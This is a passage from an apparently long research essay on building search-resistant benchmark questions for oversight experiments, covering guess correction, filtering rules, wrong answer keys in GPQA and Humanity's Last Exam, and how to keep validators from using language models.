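| Right answer for a wrong reason | Failure if the reason worked by coincidence, success if it would work again |

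Answers marked wrong need checking because graders make mistakes. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a program that accepts "4" as an answer but rejects "$4.00". This can't happen when validators pick from four options, but with short open answers, a formatting difference could make a searchable question look search-resistant.

Early withdrawals cause more errors. Suppose validators who search properly solve a question 60% of the time, but three in ten validators give up within minutes and submit nothing. If the researcher counts these withdrawals as failures, the success rate falls to 42%, and the chance that at least two of three validators fail rises from 35% to 62%.

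Validators who run out of time often pick an answer anyway. According to *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009), people guess rapidly mainly because time is short in high-stakes tests and because they aren't motivated in low-stakes ones. A large bonus makes the stakes high, so a right answer that arrives in the last minute may be a guess.

A right answer for a wrong reason is the hardest outcome to score. Suppose only one of four options has the correct units, and a validator picks it without understanding the physics. The next non-expert could do the same, so the question does not resist non-experts, and its writer should fix the options. Such cues are common in multiple-choice tests. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which models that saw only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases. But if a validator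 misreads a page about a different compound and picks the right option by chance, the next validator probably won't, and the attempt should count as a failure.

### Finding the lucky guesses

A lucky guess among four options looks exactly like knowledge. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, names this as a weakness of the usual scheme of one point per right answer, and tries several alternatives from education. Under negative marking, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer among n options costs 1/(n − 1) points, and a blank scores zero. With four options, a blind guess is then worth

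1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0

Validators would probably resent losing money after half an hour of searching, and it is hard to write good instructions for people who don't simply maximise their expected score. Paying validators to admit when they have no answer should work about as well. With a $50 bonus for a correct answer, a blind guess is worth $12.50 on average. The researcher could pay slightly more than that to anyone who searches for the minimum time and then leaves the question blank. This costs little extra, because the researcher would otherwise pay about the same for lucky guesses, and it barely changes the reward for searching, because validators could already expect that much from guessing.

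Researchers can also ask validators how confident they are in each answer. In one scheme from *Check The Scoreboard*, a low-confidence answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a medium-confidence answer scores 2 or −2, and a high-confidence answer scores 3 or −6. To maximize their expected score, validators should choose low confidence when their chance of being right is below two thirds, medium up to 80%, and high above that. Anyone guessing between two or more options should therefore choose low, so researchers can treat low-confidence right answers as probable guesses. This method will still miss lucky guesses by validators who overrate their confidence.

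The most direct check for lucky answers is to compare the validator's reasons with the question writer's. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI models that had to choose the sounder of two experiment plans, one of which contained a planted flaw. Each model saw every pair in both orders. If it chose correctly in only one order, that could have been luck, so a judge model compared its reasons with a hidden description of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of these cases, and the weaker Haiku 4.5 in about 76%, so most of these correct choices were not luck. GPQA's question writers explained their correct answers, so a researcher with a similar set could check human validators' notes the same way.

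### How many attempts validators really solved

If nobody collected reasons or confidence ratings, the researcher can still estimate how much of a group's accuracy came from guessing. Suppose validators really solve a share s of their attempts and guess blindly on the rest. Their accuracy on four-option questions is then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) / 4

and solving for s gives

s = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

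GPQA's non-experts were right 34% of the time, so s is (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 12%. Negative marking gives the same result, since 34 right answers minus a third of the 66 wrong ones is 12 out of 100. *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021) analysed answers from a university statistics course using a more general form of this model, in which informed students can also be wrong.

The estimate depends on the guesses being blind, and for scientists with a web browser they often won't be. A validator who rules out two options and picks between the others is right half the time. If this happened in 36% of attempts and the rest were blind guesses, accuracy would be

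0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.34

and nobody would have solved anything.

Eltahir and colleagues measured how much AI models gain from ruling out options. They took GPQA questions in groups of five, put all 20 options into one list, and asked models to match each question to its answer. All eleven models became less accurate, by 1 to 15 percentage points. The true effect of elimination on GPQA is probably larger, because a model can often tell which options belong to which question and eliminate as before. For example, a list of compounds can't answer a question about an energy level. These models answered without the web, so the effect for human validators could be quite different.

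The estimate can also be too low. Experts write wrong options to be tempting, so a non-expert who half understands a question may do worse than chance. If validators were right in only 15% of the attempts where they didn't solve the question, the solved share would be (0.34 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 22%. GPQA's 34% is thus compatible with validators solving the question in anywhere from none to over a fifth of attempts, and 12% is a reasonable middle estimate.

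### How often the rule keeps the wrong questions

Let p be the chance that a validator chooses the keyed answer to a question, by any means. If three validators work independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)³. There are three ways for exactly one to succeed, each with probability p(1 − p)². A lenient rule that allows one success therefore keeps the question with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

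and a strict rule that allows none keeps it with probability (1 − p)³.

| Rule | Kept if p = 0.25 | Kept if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: at most one of three correct | 84% | 35% |
| Strict: none of three correct | 42% | 6% |

A good four-option question has p of about 0.25, because non-experts can only guess. Suppose a researcher starts with 700 such questions and 300 searchable ones with p = 0.6. The lenient rule keeps about 591 good questions and 106 searchable ones, so 15% of the kept set is searchable. The strict rule keeps about 295 good questions and 19 searchable ones, which lowers the searchable share to 6% but discards more than half of the good questions because someone guessed right. Both rules require 3,000 attempts, or about five per good question kept under the lenient rule and ten under the strict one.

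Discounting guesses avoids most of this waste. If p = 0.6 for a searchable question, the correction above implies that validators really solve it 47% of the time. If the researcher could identify every guess and dropped a question only when someone had really solved it, all 700 good questions would stay, along with about 46 searchable ones. The searchable share would again be 6%, but the set would contain more than twice as many good questions. A lucky guess is as likely to remove an unsolved good question as an unsolved searchable one, so counting guesses as successes shrinks the set without lowering the searchable share. In practice the researcher will misjudge some guesses, but even a rough check of validators' reasons should save many questions.

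A bigger panel also helps. With six validators and at most two successes allowed, the researcher would keep 83% of the good questions, almost as many as under the lenient rule, and only 18% of the searchable ones. About 8% of the questions kept would be searchable, but the test would require twice as many attempts.

The strict rule discards far fewer good questions when they have short open answers. If non-experts answer a good question correctly only 2% of the time, the rule keeps 94% of such questions. *LiveBrowseComp* drops a question after a single success, which is sensible for its open answers but would discard many good questions from a multiple-choice set like GPQA.

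### When validators fail together

These calculations assume that validators fail independently. But three people from the same department may all lack the same piece of mathematics, or all trust the same misleading page at the top of the search results.

In the extreme case, either all three validators would find the answer to a searchable question or none would. With a 47% chance of success, they would all fail to find the answer to 53% of the 300 searchable questions above. About 19% of the researcher's final set would then be searchable under either rule. The strict rule would discard half the good questions without lowering that share, because all its extra rejections would come from lucky guesses.

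Real panels probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often non-experts fail on the same question when they can search. The chemists in *ChemExplain* mostly made different mistakes, but non-experts who all read the same web page may be more likely to make the same ones.

To check whether validators failed for a shared reason, the researcher can count the questions on which all three chose the same wrong option. If all three fail and each picks at random from the three wrong options, they match with probability 1/9, which is about 35 of the roughly 315 questions that the strict rule keeps in the example. A much larger count would suggest shared causes, and the researcher should look at those questions individually. Some will have a wrong option that exploits a common misconception, which is fine for an oversight experiment.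 In other cases, all three validators may have relied on the same mistaken web page, and the question could become searchable once somebody corrects the page. Sometimes the validators' shared answer will be correct because the answer key is wrong.

### Why wrong answer keys pass

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer science question with a wrong answer key. The question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. It asks how often the main model should accept the proposals if the same model plays both roles. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities. For identical models that ratio is 1, so the correct answer is exactly 1. The key gave the answer as less than 1 because its writer was thinking of small rounding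 differences in the hardware. A non-expert who looked up the formula and applied it correctly would have been marked wrong.

Suppose 60% of non-experts find the true answer to a four-option question, and the rest split evenly among the other three options. If the key is wrong and lists one of those three, only 13% of non-experts match it. The lenient rule would keep this question 35% of the time with the correct key and 95% of the time with the wrong one. For the strict rule, the figures are 6% and 65%. If the question had an open answer, hardly anyone would match a wrong key, so almost any failure rule would keep it.

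A stricter failure rule makes questions with this kind of wrong answer key more common in the final set. If 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) have such keys and the rest are mixed as before, they make up 6.7% of the final set under the lenient rule and 9.8% under the strict one.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect in image recognition, where researchers often collect hard images by keeping those that models get wrong. In one image set, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled. The effect varies a lot between sets. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images that came from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers, but for ImageNet-A the figure was 10%, about the same as the 11.1% for ImageNet itself. How much a failure rule concentrates errors presumably depends on how many labels are wrong to begin with and how strict the rule is.

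Humanity's Last Exam shows how much faulty answer keys can lower scores on text questions. Its makers kept questions that leading models had failed. Zhai and colleagues could confirm only 668 of its 2,500 questions as originally written; they revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the text questions where they corrected the question or the answer, models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%, so errors in the benchmark had caused many of the original failures.

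#### Requiring experts to succeed

The remedy is to require experts to reach the keyed answer independently, without seeing it first. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong, and an expert matches a correct key 70% of the time and a wrong key 10% of the time. If at least one of two experts must match the key, the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions falls to about 1.1%, and the researcher keeps 91% of the questions with correct keys. If both must match it, the share falls to about 0.1%, but the researcher keeps only 49% of the questions with correct keys. For most purposes, it is probably better to require one match and investigate any disagreement by the other expert, which is close to what GPQA did for its Diamond subset.

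Expert review without this requirement can miss many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Its maintainer originally estimated that 7% were faulty, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. But in June 2026 an update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which puts the share with errors at 42%. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so independent solutions would have been very expensive. A reviewer who reads a finished solution can easily overlook a mistake.

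Even independent agreement can rest on faulty reasoning. On a site hosted by NYU, GPQA's lead author writes that the only way he can think of to measure how often this happens is to have writers and validators talk through each question together. He adds that models can learn to predict writers' mistakes, so a high score doesn't prove that the answer key is right. LabIndex, a benchmark directory, reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions in GPQA's Diamond subset may be invalid, or roughly 16 of 198. Yet the best model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard misses only about seven. Either the estimate is too high, or the model matches the key on at least nine invalid questions, perhaps because it anticipates the writers' errors or has seen the published answers.

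With enough solvers, statistics can help find wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags likely errors in several benchmarks, including Diamond. Item response theory models the chance of a right answer from the solver's ability and the question's difficulty. A question that strong solvers miss more often than weak ones should be rechecked. Three validators per question are too few for this, but AI models can supply many more attempts.

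### Accuracy on the questions that remain

After filtering, it's tempting to report how the validators did on the questions that remain. But the researcher chose those questions because these particular people failed on them, so the figure will be too low. Under the lenient rule, the expected accuracy of the original validators on the kept questions is

p(1 − p)² / [(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²] = p / (1 + 2p)

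For people who guess blindly on every question, the formula gives 0.25 / 1.5, or 16.7%. They would appear to do worse than chance, although they would score 25% on new questions of the same kind. For a searchable question with p = 0.6, the formula gives 27%, which looks like guessing even though most new validators would answer correctly.

In the example with 1,000 questions, the original validators would score about 18% on the set that the lenient rule keeps, but new validators would score about 30%. Under the strict rule, the original validators would score zero by construction, and new validators would score about 27%. Researchers must therefore measure accuracy on a filtered set with people who took no part in the filtering. They should also keep the questions that these new people solve, because dropping those questions would bias the new accuracy in the same way.

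The same bias works in the other direction for GPQA's experts, since the team selected Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly. LabIndex lists the original experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the same questions. They scored just under 70%, according to press coverage quoted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many experts took part, how long they had or what tools they used, so selection may not account for the whole difference. But a drop of more than ten points is about what one would expect from new experts whose answers weren't used to select the questions.

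The 81.3% also suggests how often GPQA used its exception for demonstrable mistakes. On every Diamond question, at least one expert answered correctly. So if the figure averages both experts' answers, one expert must have been wrong at first on about 37% of the questions, twice the 18.7% of answers that were wrong.

New panels need to be large enough to give a useful figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that small samples make human baselines noisy. With one new attempt on each of 300 questions and an accuracy of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. The margin is wider if only a few people make all the attempts, because one unusually good searcher can shift the result.

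### Measuring the expertise gap

Selection distorts the expertise gap most of all, because the researcher keeps questions on which experts did well and non-experts did badly. Suppose everyone in both groups has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and the researcher keeps a question if both of two experts and at most one of three non-experts get it right. One question in eight will pass. On those questions, the experts' recorded accuracy is 100% and the non-experts' is 25%, a gap of 75 percentage points even though the groups are equally able.

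Measuring the gap fairly requires new experts and new non-experts who answer the same questions with the same tools and scoring rules. Any correction for guessing must apply to both groups. On four-option questions, the correction makes the gap a third larger, so GPQA's 31-point gap becomes about 41 points.

The comparison should also be paired, with the two groups compared on each question before averaging. Otherwise, half the questions can be useless without the averages revealing it. If experts score 90% and non-experts 28% on half the questions, and both groups score 40% on the other half, the overall figures are 65% and 34%, the same as GPQA's. Researchers could demonstrate an oversight method's value only on the first half.

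One new expert and one new non-expert per question are enough to estimate the average gap between expert and non-expert accuracy. With GPQA's accuracies and 300 questions, the estimate would be 31 points, with a margin of error of about eight. Identifying which questions have a gap takes more people per question, because one expert success and one non-expert failure could easily be chance.

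## Keeping language models out of a web-only test

GPQA's non-experts could use any website but no language model. In 2023 this rule was easy to follow, because breaking it meant opening a chatbot and typing in the question. Today a validator can break it by accident, because Google puts model-written answers above its ordinary search results, some sites have their own AI tools (such as Reddit Answers), and some browsers come with an assistant. One such browser, Perplexity's Comet, was among nine AI agents that filled in an online survey unaided in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026).

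Ordinary web pages also contain model-written text, and researchers can't screen it out. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that no detector is universally reliable, so it makes sense to count such pages as part of the web. A workable rule is that validators may read anything already online but may not use a tool that writes new text in response to their query.

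### AI answers in search results

The most common of these tools is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary results. The market research firm Similarweb found them on 43% of searches, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Ammon News' *Google’s AI search is rapidly becoming the default, new data shows* (2026). The search-analytics company Ahrefs estimates just over 20%, according to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026). The estimates presumably differ because the firms sample different searches.

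The disagreement hardly matters for a test of search resistance. If a validator makes ten searches on a question and each has a 20% chance of showing an AI answer, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If each search has a 43% chance, it is over 99%. These calculations assume that searches on the same question are independent, which they are not, and neither firm's figure is specific to technical queries. Even so, a validator who uses Google normally will probably see AI answers on many questions.

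The share of searches that show an AI Overview can also change during a test. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that about 27% of tracked brand-name searches showed one for most of September 2026. The share rose to 90.5% on 27 September and stayed above 80%. If something similar happened to chemistry queries during a test, validators who worked after the change would see AI Overviews much more often than those who worked before it.

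Telling validators to ignore the summaries is unrealistic. *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the longer summaries push the ordinary results further down the page, so validators have to scroll past an answer to reach the links. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, is easier to avoid. It accounted for only 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

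A summary may also cut a search short. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* cites a Pew study in which people clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared, though the study did not establish that the summaries caused this.

### How a breach changes the results

If a validator secretly gets the right answer from a model, the researcher may discard a good question. When three honest non-experts can only guess at a four-option question, it has an 84% chance of passing the lenient rule (at most one validator correct) and a 42% chance of passing the strict rule (none correct). If one of the three instead copies from a model that is right 90% of the time, those chances fall to 60% and 6%.

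This error is wasteful but fairly safe, since the questions that survive are still hard to look up. The opposite error, keeping a searchable question, is more harmful. Suppose honest searchers would solve a question 60% of the time, but a model gets it right only 10% of the time. A validator who copies the model's answer without searching will probably fail, and the researcher will record this as a failed search. One such validator raises the chance of keeping the question from 35% to 59%.

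Sets like Humanity's Last Exam are especially prone to the second error because their makers chose questions that leading models had failed. A wrong AI answer at the top of the search page could mislead all three validators.

### What each control stops and costs

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Deliberate use by people who follow rules | AI answers on search pages; cheating | Almost none |
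| Google's "Web" tab | AI Overviews | Chatbots, other sites' AI tools, forgetful validators | Almost none |
| Logging | Nothing directly, though it may deter use | Phones and other unlogged devices | Software and time to read the logs |
| Supervised room | Open use of chatbots and phones | AI answers on search pages | Staff, space and local validators |
| Blocking on network and device | Known AI tools, including search summaries | New tools, personal devices | Study devices and upkeep of the block list |

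An instruction not to use language models may be enough for a small group of professionals who care about the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 experienced AI researchers and relied on a rule that the researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

There is little evidence that asking anonymous workers not to use AI stops them from using it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics. They flagged 8% of participants as likely AI users in the ordinary version and none in the version that included such a request. Each group had 50 people, so the difference is only four people and could easily be chance. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn that mentioning AI may give some participants the idea of using it.

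Google's "Web" tab shows links without the AI summary. It is free, but validators have to choose it for every search unless the researcher sets it as the browser's default.

#### The control group in a laboratory study

The most thorough controls come from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use leading language models as well as the web. The other 76 could use only the web, and the team needed to be sure that they did not use language models.

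These 76 participants used Chromebooks and smartphones that the study supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known AI tools, including chatbot sites and the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could still use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube, research databases and online textbooks. They could read forums and question-and-answer sites but could not post, comment or vote, and the team blocked email, chatrooms and messaging apps. The two groups worked in separate rooms. Monitoring software recorded which applications people used and for how long.

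The limits on posting and messaging were meant to keep out human help, and they matter even more in a test of search resistance. A validator who posts a chemistry question on a forum may get an expert's answer within the hour, and the researcher would learn nothing about searching from it. The post would also put the question online, where later validators could find it.

In exit surveys, four of the 76 participants admitted to occasional AI use, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Removing them did not change the study's conclusions. The true number may be higher, because some may not have admitted it. The trial ran for eight weeks in four-hour sessions, and participants went home every day to their own devices, where only a rule prevented outside study and AI use. A validator who finishes a question in one sitting doesn't go home partway through, so the same controls should work better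 in a test of search resistance.

A firewall blocks only the tools on its blocklist, so it makes sense for a staff member to run a dozen typical searches on a study laptop before each session and check whether any AI answers get through.

#### A lighter approach

Zhang's study of novices on biosecurity tasks, by Scale AI and SecureBio, made a similar comparison with much lighter controls. Participants without AI had to search through the "Web" tab. The study's own platform, which the other group used to access models, logged every model call, so the team would have noticed anyone using it in the wrong condition. The logs did not cover chatbots opened in another window or on a phone, and the team acknowledges that it "cannot rule out" such use.

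Its main argument against cheating is that most of the people who did the written tasks had no financial reason to give better answers, because they were in-person staff paid by the hour with no performance bonus. But cheating could still have saved them effort, and the ten people who did these tasks alternated between working with and without AI, so they knew how much it could help. Widespread cheating still seems unlikely, because accuracy was about four times higher with models than without.

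The laboratory approach is probably practical for most tests of search resistance. If three non-experts each spent 35 minutes on every one of GPQA's 448 questions, the total would be 784 hours. Ten people in one room with locked-down laptops could do that in about two working weeks. Finding enough scientists from the right fields who live nearby may be harder.

### Bonuses reward cheating too

A bonus for correct answers encourages validators to search properly, but it also raises the reward for cheating. When GPQA ran its test, the temptation was small. Copying GPT-4 would have raised a non-expert's accuracy by about five points, which with a $50 bonus is worth $2.50 per question. The best model now scores 96% on the Diamond subset. For a validator who would otherwise be right 34% of the time, as GPQA's non-experts were, copying from a model that good is worth

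(0.96 − 0.34) × $50 = $31

per question, and it saves half an hour of searching.

If a validator cares only about money, the researcher can deter cheating when

d × L > $31

where d is the chance of catching a cheat on a given question and L is what the cheat then loses. If getting caught costs $200 in forfeited pay, the researcher has to catch about 16% of cases, and somewhat more to offset the effort saved.

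On ordinary online platforms, the chance seems to be far lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that researchers on Prolific approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted work, almost exactly the same rate as for unassisted work. In 60 cases the study's instructions had clearly prohibited AI, and all 60 workers still got paid. Even if the other 0.4% were all rejected for using AI, each rejection would have to cost the worker about $7,750 to cancel out the gain above.

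Zhang avoided the problem by paying no bonus, but that gives validators less reason to search hard. Hong and colleagues paid an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the study protocol, which gives people a reason to stay but wouldn't make a validator search harder on any one question.

Large bonuses for correct answers are therefore best kept to supervised rooms where language models are blocked. For validators who work at home, it is probably safer to pay by the hour and reward a good record of their searches. The researcher could also pay a smaller bonus for a correct answer, but only if the validator lists pages that lead another person to it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who already has the answer from a chatbot can find supporting pages much more easily.

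### How often paid workers use language models

Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct measurements. They matched the donated chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 pieces of work those workers submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. The 1% includes cases where the study allowed AI but excludes the use of other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

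A researcher who needs only a few validators can't rely much on the 1% figure. Sixty-eight percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, and the heaviest 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If 5% of potential validators are heavy users, a panel of six has a 26% chance of including at least one. If each panel member tries 100 questions, as in the EvoBrowseComp trial, one person can spoil a sixth of the data.

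AI use was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks. Tests of search resistance are usually long and well paid, and their questions are hard enough to make AI help attractive. The rate of AI use in such tests is therefore likely to be above 1%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

The choice of platform can matter more than anything else. In their mid-2025 survey, Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7% of participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 8% on Prolific. Closely related internet addresses appeared among 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

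These percentages depend heavily on the method. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) found that automated classifiers, behavioural signs and workers' own reports gave different estimates. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI, so their 8% is the share of cases that looked suspicious. Sehgal and colleagues could read the conversations but could not verify what the workers finally submitted.

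A worker can also hand the whole task to an AI agent. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. Cost is a weak barrier. Of the nine agents that Rilla and colleagues tested, three ran on a desktop computer for the price of electricity, and the rest were commercial agents that cost between about 5 cents and $1.81 per survey. Each agent failed at least one check for bots, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers separated agents from people best. A video-based attention check can also help. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed one, compared with 17% of agents. With a panel of six or ten people, a researcher can instead talk to everyone on a video call.

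### Signs of a breach

| Possible sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Sudden speed | A lucky guess is also fast, and AI users may be slow |
| Model-like phrasing | Multiple-choice answers contain no phrasing, and notes may quote a web page |
| Copying the question text | Honest validators paste it into a search engine |
| Frequent tab switching | Everyone who searches does this |
| Missing log data | Software can fail |
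| Right answer without a supporting page | The validator may have guessed or already known it |
| Same wrong answer as a model | A tempting wrong option also attracts people |

Researchers commonly use speed and phrasing to detect AI use, but neither is reliable. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use in their data, 28 cited unusually fast work and 28 cited an AI-like writing style. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the idea that AI users are faster. Two people who read the answers for signs of AI cleared 11 participants whose copy-and-paste records suggested AI use.

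Xu and Malkin relied mainly on copy-and-paste records, which suit surveys that people can complete without leaving the page. These records are much less useful when the task is to search the web. A validator who photographs the screen with a phone also leaves no record of copying.

Platforms' own detectors don't solve this problem. Prolific's covers only open-ended answers, so it wouldn't work on a multiple-choice test like GPQA. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Asking validators to write a few sentences on how they reached each answer would at least give the researcher something to examine.

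Those notes are most useful when read alongside the browsing log. If a validator picks the right option and gives a specialist's explanation, but no logged page contains the key idea, the researcher should ask how they reached the answer, which an honest validator can usually explain.

Researchers can also look for answers that models tend to give. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one other participant did. A test of search resistance could similarly include a few extra questions on which the popular chatbots all make the same unusual mistake. One match proves little, but a validator who gives the chatbots' wrong answer to four out of five of these questions has probably been using one.

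Asking people whether they used AI identifies only those willing to admit it. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted to using AI, even though the survey assured them that it would not affect their pay.

Stopping people from using AI doesn't guarantee that they will do the work themselves. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their lower-bound estimate of AI use fell to 27.5%, but 29% of responses were now useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. A validator who loses access to a chatbot may likewise type in anything and move on. The researcher would count that as a failed search, so the checks on effort are still needed after chatbots are blocked.

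### Questions and answers posted online

Validators who follow every rule about AI can still find the answers online. In Zhang's study, a few participants found that questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, had been posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more on other question sets. It kept LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and it asked participants not to look at the answers.

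That request is a weak safeguard. A search engine may show the answer in the preview text under a link, where participants can read it unintentionally. The team trusted participants to comply because they had no financial reason to cheat. The same request would be much riskier if participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

When a validator finds a copy of the question with its answer, researchers should record the success separately from ordinary ones. A validator who answers a chemistry question from a textbook page on the reaction has shown that the knowledge is searchable, but if they only found a copy of the answer, the chemistry may still be just as hard to look up. Researchers could test this by blocking the sites that host the question set, as long as the published claim mentions the block.

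Any later oversight experiment would have to keep the block, because supervisors with unrestricted browsers could find the same page. A question they can answer that way is useless for the experiment, however hard its chemistry is. A researcher who can't control the supervisors' browsers has to remove the leaked questions.

Before testing, the researcher can search for distinctive phrases from each question, with and without quotation marks, and drop any question that turns up. Jaffe and Sherburn went further and published none of their tasks. This protects the tasks well, but other researchers can't check them for mistakes.

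## Using search-equipped models to find searchable questions

Testing every question on people is expensive for a large set. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions. If three non-experts each spent GPQA's average of 35 minutes on every question, the work would take 4,375 hours and cost about $416,000 at GPQA's pay of about $95 an hour. The exam's organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, instead used AI models with search tools to pick out suspect questions, and people checked only those.

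### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors received $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

Writers first had to try their questions on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer was accepted only if every model got it wrong, while one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Many of the attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, since writers could change a question and try again.

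Expert review reduced the 13,000 to about 6,000 candidates, according to the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The first public set had 2,700 questions, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the organisers kept a further set private. They settled on the current 2,500 questions in April 2025.

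The first check used models without search tools, so it could not screen out searchable questions. It may even have favoured them, since a model that can't look anything up is likely to get questions about obscure facts wrong.

### What the reviewers had to judge

The reviewers therefore had to catch searchable questions. Each had a graduate degree and chose questions from their own field. Their first-round instructions were to give the lowest score to anything searchable on the web, with an estimated three to five minutes per question. In that time, a reviewer had to decide whether the question was precise and difficult enough, confirm that the models had got it wrong, look over the explanation and write feedback for the author. That left perhaps a minute or two for searching.

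In the second round, reviewers gave a low mark to questions that were easily found online. The rubric defined this as found "via a simple search online" and allowed research papers, journals and books.

One of the exam's published questions is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Even if an anatomy paper gives the number, the question is acceptable under the exam's rule as long as a simple search doesn't bring up the answer. GPQA's non-experts had time to find and read such a paper, and if two of the three had done so, the question could not have entered the Diamond subset.

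The exam's reviewers also only had to judge whether an answer would be easy to find, while GPQA's non-experts had to try to find it. An expert reviewer could misjudge this by knowing a technical term that leads to a page an outsider would miss, or by assuming that a question needs years of training when pasting it into a search engine would be enough.

A rule against questions that a simple search can answer makes sense for an exam that measures what models can do without tools. It is too weak for oversight research, where a supervisor may have half an hour and access to the same papers.

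### The check after release

After the exam's release, the organisers looked for searchable questions more systematically. They used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o search and Perplexity's Sonar models, and treated a question as suspect if a model answered it correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them. People then examined each suspect question and removed those that were easy to find on the web.

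The number of questions removed for this reason is unclear. Scale Labs announced the change together with the removal of errors the public had reported, and the organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool, so the drop from 2,700 to 2,500 reflects several changes.

Models' scores on the exam were about the same after the removals. This is weak evidence that there had been few searchable questions, because scores without search would barely have changed in any case. For example, the model o1 scored 8.0%, which would be 216 correct answers on 2,700 questions. If the organisers had removed 200 searchable questions, all of which o1 had got wrong, its score would have risen only to 216/2,500, or 8.6%. Scores with search, before and after the removals, would have been much more informative.

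The timing was also a problem because the questions and answers were already public. For about 3% of the questions, Perplexity's search agents have found copies of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Researchers need to count these finds separately, as they do with human validators, and can avoid them by running the check before publishing anything.

### Four possible outcomes

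| Without search | With search | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Search supplied the answer or part of it; a lucky guess |
| Right | Right | The model knew the answer or worked it out |
| Wrong | Wrong | The answer is hard to find; the search tool is weak; the answer key is wrong |
| Right | Wrong | A lucky guess; a misleading page; the answer key is wrong |

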